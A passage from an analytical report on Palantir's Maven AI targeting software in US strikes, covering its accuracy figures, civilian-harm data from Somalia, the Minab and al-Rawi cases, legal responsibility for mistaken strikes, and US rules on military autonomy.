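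Too many warnings would cause a different problem. If the tool flagged 300 of the 1,000 targets because their records were old, and each flag took ten minutes to resolve, staff would have 50 hours of extra work just before the assault. They would soon learn to dismiss the flags. Testers could measure both problems before a war by running the tool on a mix of sites known to have changed use and sites that have not. They should include cases where the only evidence of the change is stored in an unconnected system.

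As a safeguard that needs no AI, the database could suspend any target that nobody had compared with a current image in the past year, until a named person renewed the entry. Under that rule, the school could have stayed on the list only if someone had looked at a recent image of it, or claimed to. The rule would be weakest just before a war, when hundreds of entries might have lapsed and a commander might order staff to renew them all at once.

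## Accuracy and civilian harm after AI was introduced

Palantir's tool for re-checking targets adds another task to software whose public record mostly covers how well it labels objects. That record gives some support for using AI to search video, but it doesn't show that staff with AI choose the right targets more often or that their strikes kill fewer civilians. The Pentagon kept adding tasks without publishing evidence on either point.

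Correct labels, correct targets and civilian harm are separate measures. For the pickup on the village track, the label is correct if the software marks it as a pickup. The target is correct if the people inside are fighters whom the force may lawfully attack. The label cannot establish this, since a correctly labelled pickup may belong to a baker. Civilian harm depends on who else is nearby, which weapon the force uses and when it fires, so a strike on a correctly identified commander may still kill a family in the next car. A wrong label does no harm if an analyst notices and discards it.

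### Published accuracy figures

The best-documented figures still come from Maven's first field trial in December 2017, when the share of objects the software identified correctly rose from about 60 to about 80 per cent. Government Executive reports that the team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days. The team had trained the software on archived drone video from elsewhere in the region, and Jack Shanahan explained that a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. He considered the first five days of a deployment especially important for adjusting to these differences.

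The rise to 80 per cent is therefore good evidence that engineers could quickly adapt the software to one place, but weak evidence of how well it would work elsewhere. It is also unclear what "correctly" meant. If a model draws boxes around only ten of 100 vehicles and labels eight of them correctly, it scores 80 per cent if only the boxed vehicles count and 8 per cent if all 100 do. A combined score for people, cars and buildings could also hide a poor result for people.

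Katrina Manson's book on Maven gives much lower figures. It puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarises an article in The Intercept.

Military Times put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60 per cent in March 2026, citing Defense Department data. This matches its accuracy in the first days of the 2017 trial, but Maven may still have improved since then. The tests may have used different objects and terrain, and the article may have cited an older test.

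Users liked the early software anyway. Allen reported "strong praise" from intelligence staff in December 2017, and Shanahan later described special operators "pounding the tables" for tools they knew were "not perfect yet". Breaking Defense commented that a 50 per cent solution was vastly better than nothing. That standard is reasonable for an analyst with hours of unwatched video, but not for an officer deciding whether to attack what the software has found.

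An accuracy score for the software also means little without one for people working on the same footage. CSIS, which makes the fullest public case for the Maven Smart System, gives neither. It writes that "by all accounts" the system has improved dramatically since the Army exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it cites no test. The Department of War OIG has kept the final report of its *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* classified. The report's one recommendation is also classified and is still open. The title refers to how the agency integrated Maven, so the evaluation may not have measured accuracy.

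### When targets are rare

A single accuracy figure is especially misleading when most of what the software examines is civilian. If 50 of the 10,000 vehicles on a province's roads are military, a detector that finds 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones will raise 45 true alerts and about 498 false ones (9,950 × 0.05). Only about 8 per cent of its alerts will be correct.

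The same detector classified about 95 per cent of all the vehicles correctly. A vendor could truthfully advertise it as 90 or 95 per cent accurate, but software that never flagged anything would score 99.5 per cent on the second measure. An officer looking at an alert needs the 8 per cent figure, which is the share of alerts that are correct. The error rate reported for Lavender is at least this kind of figure, because it is a share of the cases the system flagged.

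The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on where an armed force uses the detector. Near a front line where half of the 10,000 vehicles are military, the detector would raise 4,500 correct alerts and 250 false ones, so about 95 per cent would be correct. If the force then moved it to the province, that share would drop to 8 per cent, even if the detector's error rates stayed the same.

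A human check helps, but even one that most people would call careful may leave many errors. If a reviewer dismisses 95 per cent of the false alerts and keeps 95 per cent of the true ones, about 43 military and 25 civilian vehicles remain on the list, so more than a third of its entries are still wrong.

The detector is still useful for deciding what to look at. It narrows 10,000 vehicles to 543, and a false alert takes an analyst only a minute or two to check. The danger is that staff will treat an alert as a nomination, a form of scope creep that a good score on labels can encourage. Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer on a United Nations advisory body on AI, adds that advertised success rates can be deceptive because some systems keep changing as they take in new data. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, also argues that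 even a genuinely low error rate would endanger thousands of civilians at the pace these systems allow. At 1,000 targets a day, an error rate of 2 per cent would mean 600 wrong targets in a month.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The civilian-harm monitor Airwars and The Intercept published a joint analysis in November 2026 of what happened in Somalia after Maven arrived. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates the arrival to December 2017, based on Manson's reporting, and places it at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. The analysis compares alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

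| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The analysis does not claim that Maven caused the increase. It names other factors and notes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. But the headline of Shabibi's article in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, could easily lead readers to think that AI caused the rise.

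Much of the rise in deaths reflects the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average toll per strike, which two or three unusually deadly attacks could produce. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are small, with the rounded figures implying about nine harmful strikes before and 31 after. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, a difference between the two shares at least that large would arise by chance roughly one time in five.

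The rules had also changed. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted restrictions from the Obama years. Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Looser rules could raise both the number of strikes and the danger of each one, with or without AI. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations in the four countries that also linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes. The investigation used Airwars' data, so it does not independently confirm the counts.

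The timing also suggests that the rules were responsible. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in the part of 2017 after the designation, more than in the previous five years combined, so the surge began months before Maven arrived. Amnesty and Airwars may count strikes differently, but around half of the 64 strikes in the "before" period probably took place under the new rules. A better analysis would split the data in March 2017 and again in December. If the share of harmful strikes rose in March and then levelled off, the rules would be the more likely cause. A second rise in December would be harder to attribute to the rules. With so few strikes in each period, however, the result might be inconclusive.

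However, correcting for the number of strikes could hide part of Maven's effect. Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting, and the increase in strikes is consistent with that, according to the analysis. If the software supplied the targets for extra strikes, any civilian deaths in those strikes are part of its effect, even if staff planned each strike as carefully as before. Nobody outside the military knows how many extra strikes, if any, used targets the software supplied.

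Counts of civilian deaths vary with the standard of evidence. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars had found between 71 and 139 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while US Africa Command acknowledged two. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page of later totals, gives 91 to 167 deaths for incidents that the US has confirmed or at least two credible sources have reported, and 244 to 407 for all allegations. By then the US count had reached five. The two minimums in the new comparison total 104 deaths in four years, more than either of Airwars' earlier minimums, 71 and 91, for the entire period since 2007. Unless Airwars has since revised its grades, the new comparison must include some weaker reports.

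Weaker reports matter here because their number may grow with scrutiny, which increased during the second period. Africa Command's press releases had routinely stated that a strike had harmed no civilians, but The Nation reported that the command added a line acknowledging casualty reports hours before Amnesty published its findings in 2019. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* raises the concern that researchers may attribute other countries' attacks to the United States. Such mistakes would distort the comparison only if they were more common in one period than in the other.

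It is also unclear how well the software should have worked in Somalia. Shabibi writes that the developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, but Government Executive reported in 2017 that the video came from the Middle East. If Shabibi is right, the very low scores in unfamiliar terrain may not apply to Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. Manson adds that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high", which describes the risk to the military rather than to Somali civilians.

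The analysis's more limited finding, that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia, is well supported. The same figures can't show that AI increased harm, because the looser rules might have led to fewer or more deaths without Maven.

### Barisha and Al-Rawi

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat, a 35-year-old farm worker, was about 300 metres away, on his way home from an olive press with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that helicopters arrived and "suddenly, we were hit". Both of his friends died, and he lost his right arm and partial use of his left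 hand.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results. Manson's book first made Maven's role public in 2026, so the account combines what she learned about the detection with what Barakat had told NPR years earlier.

If the account is right, the software detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, much as an algorithm found someone hiding in the bushes during the other raid in Manson's book. But somebody still had to judge that the vehicle was a threat. If Barakat's description of himself and his friends is accurate, that judgement was wrong, and better detection led to the harm by drawing attention to a car that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. It is not public what label the commander saw, or whether anyone checked it against other evidence.

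The second case comes from US air strikes in Iraq in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said soon afterwards that computer vision had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, this was the first such public statement about individual US strikes. Local reports put the number of civilians killed at up to three. In late 2024 the military considered it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died, according to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, Newswav's repost of an article in The Independent. In July 2025 the Defense Department confirmed that one man had died, and an Air Force general sent his family a letter of condolence.

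Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi was a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) describes him as the first civilian known to have died in a series of strikes that officials acknowledged were AI-assisted. But Central Command later said that it "did not know" whether AI had been involved. Without a record of what the Maven software detected, investigators can't tell whether it identified the wrong building, identified the right one without detecting him, or played no part in the strike. The case therefore provides almost no evidence about Maven's accuracy, even though the military has admitted a civilian death and an official has publicly credited the software.

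### The case that AI can spare civilians

Staff can avoid harming civilians only if they know the civilians are there, and AI can examine far more images than people can. CSIS cites a satellite company's 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Software that searched those images for homes, schools and ambulances could find civilians planners had no time to look for.

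Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski, researchers at the American research organisation CNA, analysed thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find causes of civilian harm that AI could address. In one incident described in their report, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a pilot wrongly associated information about a threat with the location of civilians and friendly forces, and attacked that location. A system that tracked all three groups might have warned the pilot before he fired. This is good evidence that software could address the causes of some deaths, but it comes from past incidents rather than a comparison of strikes with and without such software.

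Other advocates make similar arguments. Semafor argues that software could have caught changes in satellite images that people missed before the Minab strike. According to Bot Mutiny, Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war. CSIS's strongest published results concern speed and staffing, and none of these claims or results shows whether fewer civilians died.

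According to an Inside Story review of Manson's book, Maven's founders mainly wanted to improve targeting to prevent deaths among soldiers, and they don't seem to have paid much attention to reducing civilian casualties. The software could still have spared civilians, but its developers had little reason to measure whether it did.

The case for AI is strongest where the software can only delay or stop a strike. Suppose the detector from the earlier example looked for civilians near approved targets rather than for military vehicles. If only 8 per cent of its warnings were correct, staff would waste time on the rest, but a false warning would not put anyone on a target list. An error rate that is dangerous in a tool that proposes targets may therefore be tolerable in one that checks them, provided staff don't start to treat the absence of a warning as clearance.

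Someone also has to act on the warnings. In 2018 Congress required the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine to reduce civilian harm. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that the new Trump administration has tried to close the centre but needs Congress to change the law first. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites the research organisation RAND's findings that training in avoiding civilian harm was "negligible" in many US commands and that the military lacked the means to monitor trends in it. A force with those gaps would struggle to tell whether AI had made its strikes safer for civilians, even with full access to classified records.

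Comparing strikes with and without AI is also becoming harder because few strikes are now made without it. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The Pentagon could instead use recordings of old strikes for which investigators later established who was present. One group of analysts would review them with Maven and another without it, and comparing how many civilians each group noticed would test the claim without putting anyone at risk.

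## Who answers for an error

In 2025 the US military admitted that one of its air strikes in Iraq had killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The admission did not establish whether anyone had broken the law, or whether an analyst, a commander or a software company should answer for his death. Each question has a different legal test, and evidence that is enough for one may be useless for another.

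### Five kinds of responsibility

| Kind | What an accuser must show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| The state's responsibility | Its forces carried out the strike, and the strike broke an international obligation | Apology, compensation, promises not to repeat it |
| A commander's responsibility for subordinates | People under the commander's effective control committed crimes, and the commander knew or had reason to know but did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them | Prosecution |
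| Individual criminal liability | The person ordered, carried out or assisted a prohibited attack with the required state of mind | Prosecution |
| Military discipline | The person had a duty and neglected it | Reprimand, loss of command or rank, court martial |
| The supplier's contractual liability | The contract promised a function, the supplier failed to deliver it, and the customer lost by it | Repair, damages, termination |

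The state's responsibility is the easiest to establish because the accuser doesn't have to identify the officer at fault. A state answers for all acts of its armed forces, under a rule that goes back to the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare. If they hit a school after failing to verify the target, the state is responsible whether the fault lay in a database, a program or an officer.

Criminal liability depends on the individual's acts and state of mind, and an honest mistake is usually a defence. An officer who mistook a civilian pickup truck for a rocket launcher did not intend to attack a civilian vehicle. A careless mistake is rarely a war crime either. Courts disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, is enough for liability.

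A commander who orders an unlawful strike may be liable for the order itself. The separate doctrine of responsibility for subordinates applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If an analyst made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Software cannot commit a crime, so its error alone does not make the commander liable under this doctrine.

Discipline has a lower threshold. Under US military law, negligence is enough to establish dereliction of duty, though the accused must have known of the duty or had good reason to know. In October 2015, a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges.

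The supplier's contract is with the government, so victims generally can't sue on it. If they sued for negligence, the supplier could rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case that protects a contractor whose product met reasonably precise specifications approved by the government, as long as the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew of and the government didn't. A company would have a weaker defence if it knew staff were counting on a check its software never made and said nothing. *Boyle* concerned a helicopter's escape hatch, though, and it is unclear how courts would apply it to software that changes while people are using it.

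### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Most legal arguments about a mistaken strike concern three duties in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties as binding.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives, such as the pickup if it is carrying rockets to a launch site. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. If three children are walking beside the truck, a commander has to weigh the danger to them against the military value of destroying the rockets. Precautions are the practical steps that make the other two duties possible. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call off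 the strike if the target turns out to be civilian.

What is feasible depends on the circumstances. If a truck is about to launch a rocket, there may be time for one more look at the video. For a building that has stood in the same place for years, planners can usually get a current image.

Precautions are the most important of the three duties when staff rely on AI. A strike on the wrong truck isn't automatically unlawful if the attackers verified the target as well as they could. If they didn't, the state has broken its obligation, even if everyone acted in good faith. But failure to take precautions is not normally a war crime by itself, so a state can be responsible for an error for which no individual is criminally liable.

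The protocol also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a school is not in military use. This rule protects less than it seems to, because an officer who sees only "military facility" on the screen has no reason to think the building is a school.

Courts judge these decisions by the standard of a reasonable commander. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a version of this standard to proportionality in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. The tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. The test rules out hindsight, which protects commanders who were unlucky, but an officer who honestly trusted a bad source can still fail it.

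### Relying on a recommendation nobody can inspect

Commanders have long relied on information whose basis they couldn't examine. An informant's identity may be secret, and few artillery officers could check the calculations behind a radar track. A ban on acting on a recommendation without understanding how it was produced would exclude much ordinary intelligence as well as AI.

An officer can reasonably rely on a source whose workings she can't inspect if there is other evidence that it is reliable. A pilot trusts an altimeter without opening it because technicians have calibrated it, its errors are known, and it measures only height. To rely on an AI recommendation in the same way, the officer would need to know how the software performed in tests on the same kind of target in similar terrain. She would also need to know which checks the software has carried out, and have some evidence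 that didn't come from it.

This argument doesn't support relying on a program for a task that nobody assigned to it. A program's skill at finding vehicles in images is no reason to think it can detect when a database entry is ten years old. Nobody will have tested it on that task, because nobody knew it was doing it. An officer who relies on it anyway can offer, at best, the evidence that her colleagues do the same.

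But her colleagues' habits matter, because a court may hear from other officers about what was normal. If a whole headquarters relies on the software, every witness may honestly say that this was normal. The American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) shows why that should not settle the question. Two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few operators supplied their boats with radios, but the court still held the owners liable because an entire trade can be careless. That was a civil case about cargo, so it doesn't bind a court martial, but its reasoning fits a headquarters where everyone has stopped asking for a current image.

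If the supplier won't disclose how the software ranks targets, and the military won't disclose how often the software is wrong, the officer may be doing the best she can with the information she has. In that case, the more serious failure is issuing her the software without that information, and the reasonable commander test should apply to whoever decided to do so.

### One stale entry and five defences

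In an invented case, an intelligence agency recorded a building as a weapons workshop in 2019. The workshop moved out in 2021 and a clinic moved in, but nobody changed the entry. Staff at a military headquarters have come to believe that their targeting software flags old entries, although no order or contract requires it to do so. An analyst sees no warning and nominates the building as a target, a lawyer reviews the file, and an officer approves the strike, which kills 14 people.

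The agency that owns the data would point out that the entry was accurate in 2019 and carries its date, and that the agency never promised that each of its many thousands of records was good enough for an attack today. To rebut this, an accuser would have to show that the agency had missed a review deadline or ignored a report about the clinic.

The supplier would argue that its contract required it to display the record, not to check it, and that the government had tested and accepted the product. Palantir used a similar defence after Minab, when Louis Mosley, who runs its British and European business, told the BBC that "responsibility always remains with the military organization", according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. But in Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, argues that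 AI tools help staff make safety checks and target verification more consistent. If the supplier in this example had made such a claim before the strike, the analyst's lawyer would quote it, and the supplier would reply that it was describing the product in general and had promised no particular check.

The analyst can say that the software warned him about other problems, so he took the absence of a warning as a sign that there was no problem. Nobody had told him that the software ignored the age of an entry. The best evidence against him would be a written procedure that required a recent image, along with a log showing that he never requested one.

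The lawyer gave advice on the facts in the file. Her advice may well have been correct for a weapons workshop with two expected civilian deaths. She isn't trained to interpret satellite images, but she could have asked when anyone had last looked at the building.

The approving officer relied on trained staff, legal advice and software her own command had issued. She had 60 files that day and could not have investigated each one. An accuser would have to show that something in this file should have alerted her, but the software had left the relevant space blank.

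Each of these defences is at least partly true, and most refer to a check that somebody else was supposed to have made. A written order would have made several of them much weaker. If the commander had told analysts to stop requesting images because the software now checked dates, he would have had to explain why nobody had tested it for that job. The supplier might also have seen the order and objected. If the commander had instead warned analysts that the software did not check dates, the analyst would have had little excuse.

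Without either order on file, it is hard to prove that any of the five knew about the risk or had a clear duty to deal with it. The old procedure may still require a recent image, which makes the analyst the easiest to charge. He could defend himself by calling as witnesses colleagues who had also stopped requesting images, and superiors who had known and said nothing. The state has no comparable defence, because its forces struck a clinic without taking a feasible step to verify the target. Confusion about whose job that was is evidence of poor precautions.

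A very similar error happened without AI in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia and killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been looking for a Yugoslav supply office and identified the wrong building, partly because its maps were outdated. The databases meant to protect embassies still listed the old address. A committee that advised the UN tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

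### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think AI creates a deeper problem than poor records. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot fully predict what the machines will do, so it may be unfair to hold them responsible. He called this a "responsibility gap". In 2007 Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons. The programmer may have warned that the system could choose the wrong target, the commander cannot control its choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unjust, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

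The usual reply is that states and commanders stay responsible whatever tool they use. A commander who orders an artillery barrage can't predict where each shell will land, but she knows some will miss and answers for accepting that risk. The Pentagon and Palantir both take this view of AI, which benefits Palantir by placing responsibility with the customer.

The reply works well for the state but less well for the commander, because she can accept a risk only if she knows roughly what it is. With artillery she can know, because there are published error figures. If nobody has told her that software has replaced a human check, let alone how often the software is wrong, she hasn't meaningfully accepted that risk. Punishing her anyway might encourage other commanders to ask better questions, but it would be harsh.

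Sparrow's argument also applies less directly to decision support than to autonomous weapons, because a person could have looked at the clinic and stopped the strike. The gap in such cases is mostly a lack of proof, and an armed force can reduce it by recording who assigned each check and who carried it out. Some of the gap may remain even with perfect records because, as in large organisations long before AI, several small and forgivable mistakes can add up to a terrible result that no single person deserves to answer for in full.

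Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, is concerned about the opposite outcome, in which one person takes too much of the blame. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted badly. Public discussion concentrated on their errors, although the design of the automation had given them little practice for such a moment and confusing information when it came.

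Sankar's account of Minab shows how this could happen in targeting. According to Asianet Newsable, he said Bloomberg's reporting was wrong and "human error" was the likely cause, but advised people to wait for the final investigation. He also said one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks. If those were ordinary working weeks, 4,000 hours of work now take four, so "human error" refers to a mistake by someone who has a thousandth of the time and no colleagues to catch it.

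Elish's argument doesn't prove that any particular operator is innocent. An officer who had time to request an image but didn't do so deserves some of the blame, no matter how poorly designed the screen was. Minab also doesn't fit her pattern so far, because no individual is publicly known to have taken the blame.

### The UN mission's finding

On 17 September 2026 the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes on 28 February, one on the Minab school and the other on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the two attacks killed at least 178 civilians. That figure equals the 22 deaths reported at Lamerd plus the 156 the local prosecutor counted at Minab.

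The UN Human Rights Council set up the mission in 2022, and the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain chairs it. Its report is not legally binding, and its standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. The finding is therefore a serious reason to investigate but not a conviction, and it concerns a state rather than a named officer.

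*UN Report* quotes the crime in both cases as "launching an indiscriminate attack". The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found the Minab school clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. The mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there but had not adequately verified it. It considered the failure worse than negligence because US forces had attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

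In law, an attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, even if the missile hits the building it was aimed at. The mission apparently reasoned that the school was not a military objective and that US forces had not done enough to find out. A defence lawyer would answer that they had aimed at what they believed was a military objective, so this was a mistake combined with poor precautions. Which view prevails depends on whether recklessness is enough for guilt. The judges in Galić's case accepted that it was for the crime of attacking civilians, but the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

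The reported reliance on Maven could even help a defendant. A planner who wrongly thought software had checked the intelligence was less aware of the risk than one who knew nobody had. That belief might be negligent, but it counts against recklessness. Senior officials who knew about the rushed deadline and the cuts in civilian-protection staff may have been more aware of the danger, though only in general. They could know that a few of 1,000 targets were probably wrong without knowing that there was a serious risk with any particular building.

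The stale database entry and the intelligence about a commander may both have contributed, the first by making the building look military and the second by making it look like an urgent target. If a senior commander had been inside, he would have been a lawful target, and the legal argument would have been mainly about proportionality. With more than 100 children in the building, the strike would have been extremely difficult to defend as proportionate.

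Gulf News reported that Precision Strike Missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a "clearly identifiable" sports complex and residential area in Lamerd. US Central Command denies attacking the city that day, so the first dispute is about who fired.

White House spokesperson Anna Kelly dismissed the report, accusing the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and saying that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and mentioned that the United States had withdrawn from the council. Both attacked the institution without explaining how US forces verified the targets. The accusation of bias is also hard to reconcile with the report's finding that Iran's authorities had committed crimes against humanity in suppressing protests. In June, President Trump had said that "nobody" purposefully attacked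 the school, citing an investigation that the Pentagon still hasn't published. Even if he is right, the attack could still have been reckless.

### Who has answered for Minab so far

By early December 2026, nobody was publicly known to have faced discipline or criminal charges over the strike. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in October about an "apparent lack of action and accountability", The Straits Times reported. Discipline can be confidential, so the military may have reprimanded someone without announcing it.

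The Pentagon's report on the Minab strike, once published, might not settle who should answer for it. An Army inquiry into an Iranian drone attack that killed six US soldiers in Kuwait the day after Minab recommended no disciplinary action. International Business Times' *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* quotes an official's explanation that the inquiry had examined the facts of the attack, and that identifying misconduct would have required a different type of investigation. If the Minab inquiry has the same limits, it could describe every mistake in detail without establishing who should answer for them.

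Congress has a political remedy, impeachment, that doesn't require proof of a crime. In September Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that one article of the resolution links the strike to Hegseth's dismantling of civilian-protection staff and his removal of the most senior military lawyers. According to the resolution, the strike came after those decisions, but that doesn't prove they caused it. The House can impeach by a majority vote, but removal needs two-thirds of the Senate. The pressure to release the report on the strike may grow in any case, since Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the Democrats as poised to take control of both chambers and pledging intense oversight of the Pentagon.

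Iran is trying to hold the United States itself responsible. Its vice president for legal affairs, Majid Ansari, said in November that Iran had begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries, and that a complaint to the Iran-US Claims Tribunal about the February attacks was nearly ready. Yeni Şafak's *Iran files war crime lawsuits in US, European courts over attacks* reports these claims, citing Iran's official news agency. Any civil suits against the US government would face serious obstacles. European courts generally give foreign states immunity for the acts of their armed forces, and the US law that allows negligence claims against the government excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country. Criminal complaints against individual officers might avoid some of these obstacles, but Iran would need to identify the officers.

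Ansari also said that more than 2,000 complaints had reached Iranian courts. An Iranian judge could rule for a family fairly easily, but has no practical way to get the Pentagon's logs, which might show who last opened the file on the school.

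## Rules and contract terms that limit what is delegated

Regulations, laws and contracts can limit in advance which tasks military staff delegate to software. In the United States, most of these limits concern weapons that attack without a human decision, so they hardly affect a program that ranks trucks as possible targets and leaves an officer to approve strikes.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't clearly define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for missing a chance to clear up such ambiguities. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase had not changed and was central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous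 weapons. Under this standard, a person may assess the surroundings, decide to deploy a weapon and then let it operate without manual control, according to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it. Developers must also repeat safety tests after they change the weapon's software. These steps could catch a change in the weapon's task or environment.

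The directive's rules don't apply to most decision support, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The exclusion fits the directive's purpose of preventing weapons from attacking unintended targets. Software that recommends a target doesn't fire on it, and the person who approves the strike intends to attack that target.

The directive's definitions leave a similar gap. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets "selected by an operator", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). If software ranks 200 trucks and an officer approves the first ten in five minutes, missiles fired at those ten still meet the definition. The directive would therefore cover neither a new task for the ranking software nor the officer's growing reliance on it. Even for weapons, outsiders can't easily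 tell how well the directive works, because the Pentagon enforces it internally and, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), has disclosed little about how it applies the policy.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. No new version appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum calls for annual reviews and for autonomous weapons that respect the chain of command. The summary does not mention extending the directive to target recommendations. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), worried that the revision would weaken existing rules, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any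 change that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so some members of Congress may see a new version before the public does.

### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress sets much of defence policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reviews the AI provisions of the act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1533 comes closest to a rule against scope creep. It orders a Pentagon team to create a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI models, and to match the level of assessment to the risk of the final use. Under a well-written process, staff approved to use a model for summaries would need a second approval before using it to rank targets.

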